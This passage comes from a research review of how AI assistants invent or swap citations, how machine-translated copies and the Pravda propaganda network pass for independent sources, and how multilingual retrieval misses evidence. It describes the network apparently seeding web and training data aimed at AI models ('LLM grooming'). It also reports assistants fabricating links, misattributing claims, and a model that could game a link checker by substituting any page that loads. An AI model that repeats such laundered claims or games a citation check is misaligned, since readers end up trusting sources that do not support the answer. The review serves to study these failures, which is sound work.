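These rows add up to 23,269 links. The paper's abstract gives 53,090, which seems to include systems that the researchers later excluded.

Rao and colleagues conclude from pooled figures that deep research agents invent links more often than ordinary models with search, at 10.7% against 4.8%. Google's agent weighs heavily on the pooled rate because it supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented links less often than most of the ordinary models. The researchers suspect that Google's agent combines parts of real addresses into new ones, while OpenAI's may be limited to citing pages it has visited, but they could not test this without access to the systems.

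The four GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models gave about 109 dead links in total, and the Wayback Machine had no copy of any of them. Real search results usually include a few pages that have since disappeared. The absence of such pages among the dead links suggests that these models wrote the addresses from memory, even though they had access to search.

The method's weak point is its reliance on the Wayback Machine. Rao and colleagues call their rates a lower bound, but the method counts a real page as hallucinated if it went offline before the archive saved it, which pushes the rate up. They acknowledge that the archive's coverage is uneven and cite, among other studies, one about Arabic websites. If the website of *Swasthya Barta*, the imaginary Bengali newspaper, had closed before anyone archived it, the method would count a correct link to its report on the wells as hallucinated.

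The team also put 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields to three newer models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 168,021 links, 8.2% were dead, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. These figures include both invented and stale links. The links come from the search tools' records rather than the text of the answers, so many of the dead ones are probably outdated search results and not inventions.

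To repair bad links, Rao and colleagues wrote urlhealth, an 83-line program that a model can call to check its citations. The program requests a page and returns one of four verdicts:

- live, if the page loads
- dead, if the page is missing but the Wayback Machine has a copy
- likely hallucinated, if the page is missing and there is no copy
- unknown, for anything else, such as a blocked request or a timeout

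The model can then replace or remove the link and check again. The three newer models answered 435 of the experts' questions this way. The share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing links that the program had already rejected, in some cases for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still bad. For the three larger models, the program marked between 10% and 20% of links as unknown, though most of a sample of these belonged to working sites.

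This remedy for dead links is effective and takes little effort, but it covers only the existence test. A model can pass the urlhealth check by replacing an invented address with any page that loads, which would turn a fabricated source into a swapped one. The experiment did not measure whether the final links supported the answers.

Rao and colleagues also did not report separate results for the Chinese and English questions in DRBench, which would be easy to compare because the answers already exist. Naser's prompts were all in English, and he lists scholarship in other languages among the areas his audit does not represent.

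### The same news questions in 14 languages

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a much better source on languages. This study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity a common set of 30 questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Four broadcasters asked in English and the rest translated the questions. The broadcasters' own journalists then rated the 2,709 answers.

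The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. These include claims that the cited page does not support, answers with no source, and credit to an outlet that nobody can verify. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

Three of the four assistants gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK plausible links to pages that did not exist. Such links sometimes pointed to a broadcaster's website, and NRK worried that readers would think the broadcaster had quietly deleted an article.

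In other cases, the assistant swapped one source for another, sometimes in a different language. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked in Swedish who the Pope was, ChatGPT described Francis, who had died the month before. It cited the English Wikipedia article about Yle as the source for his election in 2013.

Radio France asked Gemini in French whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini credited a satirical Radio France programme but linked to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, which contained none of the information. Gemini attributed another claim to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a *Le Monde* article behind a paywall, so even a careful reader could not have found out where the claim started.

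The EBU says the study shows that AI misrepresents news "no matter which language, territory, or AI platform is tested", but the rate of sourcing problems varied widely. The study divides the answers into 23 sets, one for each pairing of broadcaster and language. Yle has two because it tested both Finnish and Swedish. Significant sourcing problems affected 14% of the answers in the best set and 51% in the worst. The comparison gives only this range and does not name the sets.

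Chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Each set has about 120 answers, so if the true rate were 31% everywhere, nearly all the sets should fall between about 23% and 39%. But language may not be the cause. The broadcasters differ in how much they publish online and how easily assistants can read their websites. Some journalists may also have rated more strictly than others, despite efforts to align their ratings. The BBC/EBU team warns that it did not design the study to compare languages.

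Two other results suggest that English has an advantage. Answers to questions in English were significantly more likely to contain at least one link. The BBC's results were also better than average. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 47% of the BBC's answers, compared with 72% across all broadcasters, and the other three assistants had them in 10% to 15%. But the BBC figures include some extra questions, and the BBC has an unusually large website, so this isn't a clean comparison either.

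The Georgian broadcaster GPB found that assistants mostly fell back on English-language summaries, even when it asked them to use its own site, 1tv.ge. It also reported that Perplexity found nothing on the site about Musk's alleged salute and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute". Perplexity had attributed a denial to a site that had not covered the story. This could happen in any language, but it is more likely where an assistant finds less of what a broadcaster has published.

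The wording of the questions probably made sourcing look worse than it is for ordinary users. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. The journalists noted incorrect or unverifiable credits of this kind in 54% of Gemini's answers, but in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The team suspects that the request prompted these credits. Someone who asks about Orbán without making that request would give Gemini less reason to mention Swedish television.

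The results are also dated, because the assistants have changed a great deal since the study. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind had already fallen from 51% to 37% in the six months before the study. The EBU was still quoting the study's results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

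### How databases distort comparisons between languages

It might seem simple to repeat Naser's audit in Bengali, Arabic or Japanese and compare the rates. The trouble is that a database cannot distinguish a work that doesn't exist from one it doesn't list. Suppose that a share *h* of a model's references is invented, and that the database lacks a share *m* of the real works it cites. If no invented reference finds a match, then:

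unmatched share = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *m*

Suppose a model invents 10% of its references in both English and Bengali. If the audit's database lacks 2% of the real English works the model cites and 40% of the real Bengali ones, 11.8% of the English references and 46% of the Bengali ones will have no match. The model would appear about four times worse in Bengali, even though it invents references at the same rate in both languages. These numbers are hypothetical, but Zhao and colleagues do name non-English journals as a source of false alarms.

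Translated titles make this worse. If a reference gives the title of a Greek book chapter only in English and the database has it only in Greek, the two titles share no words. Under Naser's formula, the reference would score at most 40 and count as hallucinated, even if the authors and year were right. If the authors' names were also in a different alphabet, it would score at most 20.

Zhao and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem, because the baseline already includes works that were always missing from the databases. But it underestimates the share of invented references. Some of them replace real references that would have gone unmatched anyway, so subtracting the baseline *m* from the unmatched share leaves *h* × (1 − *m*). In the example above, the estimate would be 9.8% for English and only 6% for Bengali. This bias hardly affects Zhao and colleagues' totals, because so few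 references are unmatched overall, but it would matter to anyone who used the method to compare languages.

The baseline can also shift. If authors now use language models to translate the titles of real foreign works in their reference lists, more of these works will go unmatched than before 2023, and the method will count them as invented. Nobody seems to know how often this happens, but it probably explains little of the rise in fields where nearly all the literature is in English.

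*HalluCitation Matters* suggests treating a paper as doubtful if three or four of its references fail to match database records, since accidental failures rarely come in groups. This is sensible for computational linguistics, but a historian of Bengal might cite thirty works that are all missing from the databases for the same reason, so the rule would single out the authors who read most widely in other languages.

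Checkers can miss invented works too. Zhao and colleagues accept a reference if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited the same title, but invented titles now appear there because papers have cited them. They also remove non-academic sources before counting, so an invented article in a Bengali newspaper would probably not be counted. The check in *HalluCitation Matters* starts from references that mention arXiv or the field's main conferences, so it would miss a reference to an invented Bengali book.

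Loosening the title match doesn't solve this, because it accepts invented titles as well as badly translated ones. A fair comparison would need people who can search catalogues in each language to check at least a sample of the references that fail.

### A swapped source in an audit of citations

Naser's review of earlier work describes a study by Mugaanyi and colleagues that checked 3,451 references from four models and found that more than 80% were invented when the prompts mentioned lower-income countries. This suggests that models may do worst on places with less published literature, and in many of those places people write in languages other than English.

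In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References*, Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested one model, GPT-3.5, on ten topics and collected 102 references. They compared the natural sciences with the humanities, not richer countries with poorer ones, and used only topics published in English. About three-quarters of the references in each group were real.

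The natural sciences and the humanities differed mainly in their DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to articles. The DOI did not exist or belonged to another work in 61.8% of natural science references and 89.4% of humanities references.

Rao and colleagues get this study partly wrong as well. They give the rate of invented DOIs as 89.4% in the humanities and 29.1% in the natural sciences. The second figure seems to come from subtracting the 70.9% of references whose DOI existed from 100%, which leaves out real DOIs that belonged to other works. Measured the same way as the humanities figure, the natural sciences rate is 61.8%, so the gap between the fields is less than half as large as they imply.

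Naser's citation is therefore a swapped source. The description may belong to a different paper, and nothing shows whether a person or a language model mixed them up. Naser's own program would not have caught the error, because the title, authors and year in his reference list are all correct.

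## Translated copies that pass for independent sources

A citation audit starts from the page an assistant cites. If that page is an uncredited translation, the claim's original source was lost before any model read it. Some publishers translate articles to earn advertising money, Wikipedia editors do it to fill gaps, and one large network of websites does it to spread Russian propaganda. A reader who finds the same article in five languages may think that five independent sources agree.

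### Why agreement among copies adds no evidence

Suppose *Swasthya Barta*, the imaginary Bengali newspaper, looks into 2,000 claims, of which 1,000 are true. It prints 900 of the true claims and 100 of the false ones, so a claim in the paper is 90% likely to be true. Five foreign websites then translate everything the paper prints. Each claim now appears in six languages, but 100 of the 1,000 are still false.

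A second, equally reliable newspaper that investigates for itself would print 810 of those 900 true claims but only 10 of the 100 false ones.

| Where the claim appears | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One newspaper | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| The same newspaper and five translations | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Two newspapers that investigated separately | 810 | 10 | 98.8% |
| Three newspapers that investigated separately | 729 | 1 | 99.9% |

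By Bayes' rule, each further report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

where both probabilities take the earlier reports as given. For the second newspaper this is 0.9/0.1, or 9. A website that translates every article will carry a printed claim whether or not it is true, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were. A translator who checked the claims first would push the ratio above 1, so copies can be worth something. Conversely, two newspapers that relied on the same faulty laboratory would be less independent than they look, even if neither copied the other.

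### How much of the web is translated

The best-known count, now old, comes from *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024). The team started from sentence pairs that other researchers had matched automatically in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If an English sentence matched both a Spanish and a Portuguese one, they put all three in one group. Of the resulting 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, 57.1% belonged to groups of three or more languages.

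The 57.1% is a share of the collection, not of the whole web, because the collection leaves out sentences without any translation. In the underlying crawls, 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had at least one translation. Smaller languages depend more on mass translation. The average sentence appeared in 4.0 languages for the ten languages with the most text and in 8.6 for the ten with the least.

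Thompson and colleagues inferred from the lower quality of the large groups that machines had produced most of them. An automatic quality score averaged 74.5 for sentences found in two languages and 68.3 for those found in eight or more. They also looked up 100 of the widely translated English sentences and found that most came from low-effort articles, such as one giving six tips for new boat owners. The articles seemed to have been written first in English, probably to sell advertising.

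The inference is reasonable, but the study has limits. The software that matched the sentences slightly favours machine translations over human ones, and Common Crawl finds new pages by following links, which often lead to other language versions of the same page. Both could inflate the figures. The paper's most worrying conclusion is that machines wrote much of the web in the smallest languages, but it lacks direct figures for them. Calculating a share requires the total amount of text, which was available for only 54 of the 90 languages, and the missing 36 are the smallest. The data also predate ChatGPT, since the crawls ended in February 2020.

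Nobody seems to have repeated the count on newer text. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) reports that speakers of 23 languages read random samples from the huge multilingual text collection of the same name and marked unnatural documents. That category includes "very obvious machine translation", but also lists of search keywords and boilerplate. Of two people who read Czech samples, one marked 34% as unnatural and the other 1%, and both would miss good machine translation.

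Automatic detectors aren't ready for a web-wide count of machine translations either. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) tests them in English, Spanish, Swahili and Afrikaans. For Swahili and Afrikaans, the test translations came from the same four systems as the training examples. A detector used for a web-wide count would have to recognise output from systems that weren't in its training data.

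The share has probably grown since 2020 because translation has become cheaper and better. Much of this is ordinary publishing. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) describes a prolific contributor to the Italian Wikipedia who created 57 articles that a detector flagged as AI-generated. The contributor explains in their sandbox, a personal page for drafts and notes, that the articles are translations from the French Wikipedia. Few readers of the articles would look for the credit there. The paper also warns that translators can carry an AI-written article from one Wikipedia into others.

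### A network that republishes in dozens of languages

The most closely studied case of deliberate copying is the Pravda network, named after the Russian word for "truth" and earlier known as Portal Kombat. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes several hundred news sites in *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) and links them to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

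According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and writes nothing of its own. It relies heavily on machine translation and publishes on sites for particular countries or subjects, such as Denmark or NATO. Because one of its English sites has only about 955 visitors a month, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suspected that the intended audience was AI models. It called the tactic "LLM grooming".

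Several reports about the network repeat a single estimate of its output, but misstate what it measures or where it came from. The American Sunlight Project counted about 20,000 new articles every 48 hours and estimated from this that the network publishes some 3.6 million a year. NewsGuard wrote that 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", although its own audit found links to only 92. Within a week, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) credited NewsGuard with finding that AI tools had incorporated millions of the network's records. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), about a multilingual model whose developers removed the network's sites from its training data, correctly gives the figure as the number published, but attributes it to "subsequent investigations" in the plural.

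The network's articles have reached sources that AI models use. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Almost half were in Russian and almost a third in Ukrainian, with 133 in English. DFRLab sees signs of a strategy in the choice of topics, but the link count doesn't show why editors added them. On the social media platform X, many of the user-written notes that linked to the network did so to debunk it.

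DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that the number of archived pages in Common Crawl from the English-language Pravda site grew from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. That is still very few compared with the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly crawl, and an archived page does not necessarily end up in a model. When DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, the model completed it almost word for word. But it could not reproduce anything from another Russian propaganda site, which had nearly 10,000 archived pages. Most Pravda articles are too recent for this model to have learned, so the test is weak evidence about the Pravda network itself.

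### The dispute over how often chatbots use it

In its audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a prompt written to produce misinformation. The prompts NewsGuard quotes are in English. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. Fifty-six answers, or 12%, linked to Pravda articles.

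In one case, a chatbot was asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He hadn't, and the app was never available in Ukraine. The chatbot said he had banned it in response to critical posts and cited three articles, all from the same Pravda site. The answer looks well sourced, but the second and third articles provide no independent evidence for the claim.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues dispute that the infiltration succeeded. In April 2025 they put 13 English questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% linked to the network. Most of the answers that linked to it called the claim unverified or tied it to disinformation, though about a third presented the network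 as one side of "conflicting reports".

The two studies differ more on false claims (34% versus 5%) than on links. On the five questions that Alyukov and colleagues borrowed from NewsGuard, 14 of 160 answers (9%) linked to the network, close to NewsGuard's 12%. Much of the gap on false claims probably comes from the method. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were meant to elicit misinformation, and NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a caveat. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain questions and requested a yes or no first. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts.

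Averages across chatbots hide large differences. In the second study, ChatGPT and Gemini never linked to the network, and Grok linked to it 6 times. The other 28 links were among Copilot's 104 answers, a rate of 27%.

Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 Pravda links came from narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia, rather than broad ones, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. This is good evidence about where the problem appears, although the researchers wrote five of the narrow questions to match stories found only on Pravda sites.

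It is weaker evidence against deliberate planting. The researchers reason that a network trying to exploit gaps would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas this one translates everything. But translating everything fills the gaps too, whether or not the network aims at them. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote NewsGuard's audit, also recognizes the gaps, and in June 2025 published *AI and Data Voids*, an article on how propaganda exploits them. The remaining dispute is mostly about how often ordinary users ask such narrow questions, which neither study measured.

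An audit with broader questions fits the data-void explanation. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on five topics about the war, such as peace talks and refugees. Each topic had a neutral, a biased and a malicious question, asked in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources, and the share rose from 11% for neutral questions to 24% for malicious ones. Only two links in the study went to the Pravda network.

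The query language made little difference. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers in Spanish and Italian and in 9 of 60 in French and German, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sources that came up for Spanish and Italian questions were mostly in English, so readers usually saw the claims in translation.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that appear on Kremlin-aligned sites but get little mainstream coverage. Claude repeated the contested claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%. Mistral presented it as true in 48% of those cases and Claude in 28%, or about a third of all Mistral's answers and a fifth of Claude's. These rates apply to the questions most likely to cause trouble, so comparing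 them with ISD's 18% would not show a trend.

### Following a copy back to its original

Most of this research counts domains. The Wikipedia search and the audit by Alyukov and colleagues record whether a link leads to a Pravda site, but not which article the page copied. NewsGuard did trace one false claim, about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump, to a staged video by a Russian influence operation. Thompson and colleagues matched sentences across languages but did not determine which version came first.

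Checking pages against a list of known propaganda domains is also a poor way to find pro-Kremlin content. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained coders to read 2,183 search results in nine languages, collected in January 2024, and decide whether each supported a particular pro-Kremlin narrative. The researchers then compared the coders' verdicts with such a list. The list caught only 35% of the 388 supporting pages, and more than half of the pages it flagged did not support the narrative. Its F1 score, which combines both kinds of error on a scale from 0 to 1 (perfect), was 0.64 for Russian but 0.07 for German. Of the pages it missed, 69% were on sites such as mainstream news outlets and government pages. Those pages aren't necessarily copies, since a columnist can reach the Kremlin's conclusion independently.

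ISD found that ChatGPT cited the same English-language article on an Azerbaijani website when asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes. Maristany de las Casas identified it as an RT article that the website had reposted. The European Union has sanctioned RT, but the link leads to an obscure Azerbaijani outlet and appeared next to verified sources. Somebody who checked the answer by asking again in another of those languages would have got the same RT article.

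Sometimes the model itself traces the copies to their source. The GDI study asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude reported the claim but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting the Russian Defence Ministry, in effect reducing several sources to one. Mistral answered the same question eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

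A study by the think tank Demos comes closest to measuring how often AI models omit the origin of a claim. InternetUA's *Дослідження* ("Study", 2026) reports that Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models on claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation. About one in six answers supported the claims, 52% refuted them, and 31% used them without mentioning where they came from. The Ukrainian article is also the product of a chain of copies, but readers can trace it back to Demos because it names zn.ua as its source and the *Observer*, a British newspaper, as the outlet that reported the study.

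Blocking known sites does not necessarily keep their claims out of a model's answers. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 to 1 out of 34. The number that agreed with the false or contested claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is small, but this is what one would expect if the claims also reach the model through unlisted sites.

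## Experiments on finding and reading evidence in other languages

Several experiments vary the language of the documents that an AI system searches, and measure what it finds and whether it answers correctly. During search and ranking, systems often miss evidence that isn't in the language of the question. Once models have such evidence, they extract simple facts from it fairly well.

Most of these studies score answers, not citations, so they are only indirect evidence about provenance laundering. When the search misses the original source, the model may cite another source in its place, answer from memory, or decline to answer. A correct answer gets the same accuracy score whether it is based on the substitute source or on memory.

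### Search favours the language of the question

Many retrievers convert the question and each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and return the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. Ideally, a text and its translation would have almost the same embedding. *Faux Polyglot* (Sharma, Murray and Xiao, 2024) tested eight embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Voyage on 170 documents in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. The documents describe a fictional festival and a fictional war, and Google Translate produced the translations.

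On average, 68% of the ten top-ranked documents were in the language of the question. The five languages seem to have equal shares of the collection, so the figure would have been about 20% if language had no effect on ranking.

Users may welcome this, since most people prefer to read in their own language. But because the documents are translations of one another, the result also means that a machine translation into the user's language tends to outrank its original, and an uncredited copy would have the same advantage.

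The second most favoured language varied by model. For questions in German, Chinese and Hindi, OpenAI's older ada-002 favoured Arabic documents over those in other foreign languages, while its successors favoured English ones.

Sharma and colleagues also gave language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, two conflicting accounts in different languages. The answers followed the account in the language of the question 42% of the time and the foreign one 30% of the time, and only 9% drew on both. But when the question concerned a fact that only one account contained, the models used the foreign account almost as often as the other (40% versus 41%). They could evidently use foreign documents, but users had to know what to ask for. (Which document a model *cites* when it has several to choose from is a separate question, covered in the next section.)

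### Ranking documents before and after translation

Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, measured how much a document's language affects its rank. For each question, they retrieved 50 Wikipedia passages, translated the foreign ones and ranked them again. For a Korean question about when Britain abolished slavery in the Caribbean, an English passage with the answer ranked 34th. After translation into Korean, it ranked second. Only the top five passages normally go to the model, so it would have received the translation but not the original.

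Their score for each question is:

score = 100 × places gained / places that could have been gained

The passage on slavery gained 32 of a possible 33 places. A passage that falls in the ranking scores zero. For English questions, the average score was 56 for passages translated into English and between 33 and 37 for passages translated into seven other languages. For Korean questions, the average was 41 for Korean translations and 43 for English ones. Park and Lee conclude that retrievers favour passages in the language of the question and in widely used languages, above all English.

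The gap for English questions is large, but the smaller differences are hard to interpret. The score ignores passages that fall in the ranking, so randomly shuffling 50 passages would produce an average score of 34. Scores in the mid-thirties may reflect little more than chance.

The quality of the translation matters too. In one case, the translation system turned a Japanese baseball page into repetitions of "Changing the line-up", and the page rose from 31st to fifth in the rankings for a question about basketball free throws. When GPT-4o-mini translated instead, in a small test with 100 questions, Korean beat English for Korean questions by 47 to 43. English may have led earlier because the system used then translated better into English than into Korean.

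The questions could also favour English, because they come from a dataset based mainly on the English Wikipedia. A retriever may pick English passages simply because they contain the answers. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) makes the related argument that "structural priors" can dominate the scores in earlier measures of language preference, and it removes their effect statistically.

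### What biased ranking costs

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *All Languages Matter*, tried to estimate how much better the answers would be if rerankers chose the best evidence in any language. They tested questions in 13 languages, with a retriever that found 50 passages and a reranker that chose five. With the BGE reranker, most of the five passages were in English or the language of the question. The paper gives the share as "more than 70%" in one place and "around 60%" in another.

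To estimate the best score possible from choosing the right language, the researchers grouped the same 50 passages by language, had the model answer from the top five in each language separately, and kept the best answer. They scored each answer by the share of the correct answer's three-character sequences it contained. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 48.9 with the normal ranking and 63.6 with the best language for each question.

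One question was who plays the blue lady in *The Fifth Element*. The reranker placed five unhelpful passages in the question's language first and the decisive foreign-language evidence tenth. The model didn't receive that evidence and made up an answer.

The gap of almost 15 points probably overstates how much language bias hurts performance, because the comparison gives the model several attempts and uses the correct answer to pick the best one. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering correctly from the passages in each of three languages. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds 78% of the time, even though no language has better evidence than the others. Real attempts are less independent, but luck must still account for some of the gap.

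Wang and colleagues also propose a fix, LAURA, which retrains the reranker on passages that helped models answer. Four models answer each training question from one passage at a time, and a passage counts as useful if their average score is at least 0.8 out of 1. After training, the BGE reranker's mix of languages was much closer to the estimated best mix, with the standard measure of the distance between them falling from 0.203 to 0.090. Yet Llama's score rose only from 48.9 to 49.9 with BGE, and by about two points with another reranker.

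If language bias caused most of the 15-point gap, removing over half of the imbalance should have helped more. Perhaps the reranker now picks the right languages but still the wrong passages. Even if answers improved, provenance might not, because LAURA rewards any passage that leads to the right answer, whether original or copy.

### A repair that adds claims to the evidence

Park and Lee propose a different repair, called DKM-RAG, short for Dual Knowledge Multilingual RAG. It works in four steps:

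1. The system retrieves and reranks passages in all languages.
2. It translates the top passages into the language of the question.
3. A language model rewrites each translated passage, adding what it knows about the question and removing what seems redundant.
4. The answering model receives both the translated and the rewritten passages.

On the same three-character measure, the repair raised Aya Expanse 8B's score from 40.6 to 55.0 for Korean questions, from 32.6 to 44.6 for Chinese and from 80.1 to 82.6 for English. Translation alone brought Korean to 49.7 and Chinese to 38.3, so rewriting added another 5.3 and 6.3 points. With the repair, all four models tested scored within 0.2 points of each other in each language, although without it their scores for Chinese questions ranged from 17 to 34. This suggests that the final score depends more on the rewritten text than on the model that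 reads it.

The rewriting is a problem for provenance because the prompt tells the model to use "known facts (parametric knowledge)" and combine them seamlessly with the passage, without additional explanations. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which branch of government the US president heads. The retrieved passage doesn't mention the executive branch, but the rewritten one does in its first sentence. If the system cited the retrieved passage for this, the reader would get a true answer attributed to a passage that doesn't contain it.

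The added claims can also be false. When asked about the first British governor in India, the system retrieved a passage that calls Sir John Child the unofficial first governor-general of the British settlements there. The rewritten version adds that his appointment in 1681 made him the first British governor, but the dataset's accepted answers are Warren Hastings and William Bentinck. Park and Lee report this as a failure of their method. They didn't test citations, but a system like this with citations would have to record which sentences came from the passage and which from the model.

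### Newer agents lose evidence too

Newer models have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as agents that search repeatedly before they answer. The test has 830 difficult questions in English and a fixed collection of documents. GPT-5.4 translated the documents that contain the evidence, so the evidence was in 12 languages, including English, Japanese, Swahili and Yoruba. In one version of the test, all the evidence for a question is in the same language. In the other, the researchers assigned each of these documents a language at random.

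| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Original evidence | Languages mixed at random | One language per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 64.7% | 48.8% | 42.3% |
| Evidence found | 72.8% | 59.8% | 53.8% |
| Answers with citations | 88.1% | 79.6% | 74.5% |
| Citations that point to the evidence | 85.8% | 79.6% | 70.8% |
| Evidence that the answer cites | 61.3% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

Unlike the other studies, this one also scores citations. With the original evidence, about 14% of DeepSeek's citations pointed to documents outside the verified evidence. That share doubled to 29% when the evidence for each question was in a single language. Some of these citations may replace the correct source with a wrong one, and others may point to other documents that happen to support the answer. The score counts both as errors.

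More searching helped, but it did not make up for changing the language of the evidence. At its highest effort setting, GPT-OSS-20B made about 29 searches per question and answered 15.2% correctly when the evidence for each question was in one assigned language. With the original evidence, it reached the same accuracy in about two searches.

To separate finding evidence from reading it, Lu and colleagues gave three of the agents all the evidence directly. Qwen3.6-35B answered 93.9% of questions correctly with the original documents and 89.2% with one language per question. When it had to search, its accuracy was 38.6% and 18.0%, respectively. Most of the loss therefore occurred in finding the evidence.

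The results by language also suggest that Qwen3.6 had more trouble finding evidence than reading it. When it had to search, it answered 30 of 70 questions correctly with English evidence, 18 of 69 with French, 5 of 69 with Yoruba and 3 of 69 with Japanese. When it received the evidence directly, it answered 65 of the Yoruba questions and 51 of the Japanese ones correctly. Each language had different questions, so the exact order means little. But Japanese is not a low-resource language, so a shortage of text can't fully explain the poor search results.

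The set-up may exaggerate the difficulty, because the researchers translated only the evidence and left the distracting documents in the original language. The penalty might be smaller where the irrelevant documents are in other languages too. But the set-up is fairly realistic for an obscure local story. A reader who asks in English about the village wells in the invented *Swasthya Barta* report would also be searching for one Bengali article among many English pages about arsenic.

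The problem remained in November 2026, when *CocoonBench* (2026) reported tests of ten combinations of models and search agents on questions that require evidence from more than one language. The agents often failed to search all the necessary languages, or searched them all without assembling a verifiable chain of evidence.

### Understanding a passage and combining several

A wrong answer from a foreign-language document can mean that the model misunderstood the document, failed to combine it with other evidence, or gave the right answer in the wrong language. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2025), in *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, separated misunderstanding from answering in the wrong language, using four small models and questions in 48 languages. In one test, the models only had to choose A, B, C or D, so their ability to write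 in the language of the question hardly mattered.

| Correct choices | No passage | Passage in the question's language | Passage in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 46.6% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.8% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1% | 66.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.4% | 58.4% | 57.0% |

Foreign passages helped about as much as passages in the language of the question. Passages in the question's language did have an advantage when the models had to write an answer to an open question, but on one large set of questions this advantage shrank considerably once the researchers accepted correct answers in any language. Aya then scored 73.6% with a passage in the question's language, 71.1% with a foreign one, and 77.7% with three useful foreign passages. This is a good reason to search across languages, especially since for 88% of the Khmer questions in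 this set, only foreign passages contained the answer.

Passages that lacked the answer reduced accuracy far more than passages in another language did. When Qi and colleagues added three passages that were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer, Aya's accuracy fell from 71.1% to about 47%, whatever language the added passages were in.

The researchers also examined Aya's internal calculations to estimate which passages had influenced its answers. For 50 questions from each of two datasets, the model had one useful passage in a foreign language and three distracting ones in the language of the question. On average, about one of the three distractors influenced the answer more than the useful passage did. In such cases, a citation to the useful passage would pass the support test even though another passage may have influenced the answer more.

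The study identifies useful passages only by checking whether they contain the text of the correct answer. This can count a passage that mentions Berlin as useful even if it doesn't say that Berlin is the capital of Germany. Exact matching also rejects some correct answers because they are paraphrased or spell a name differently.

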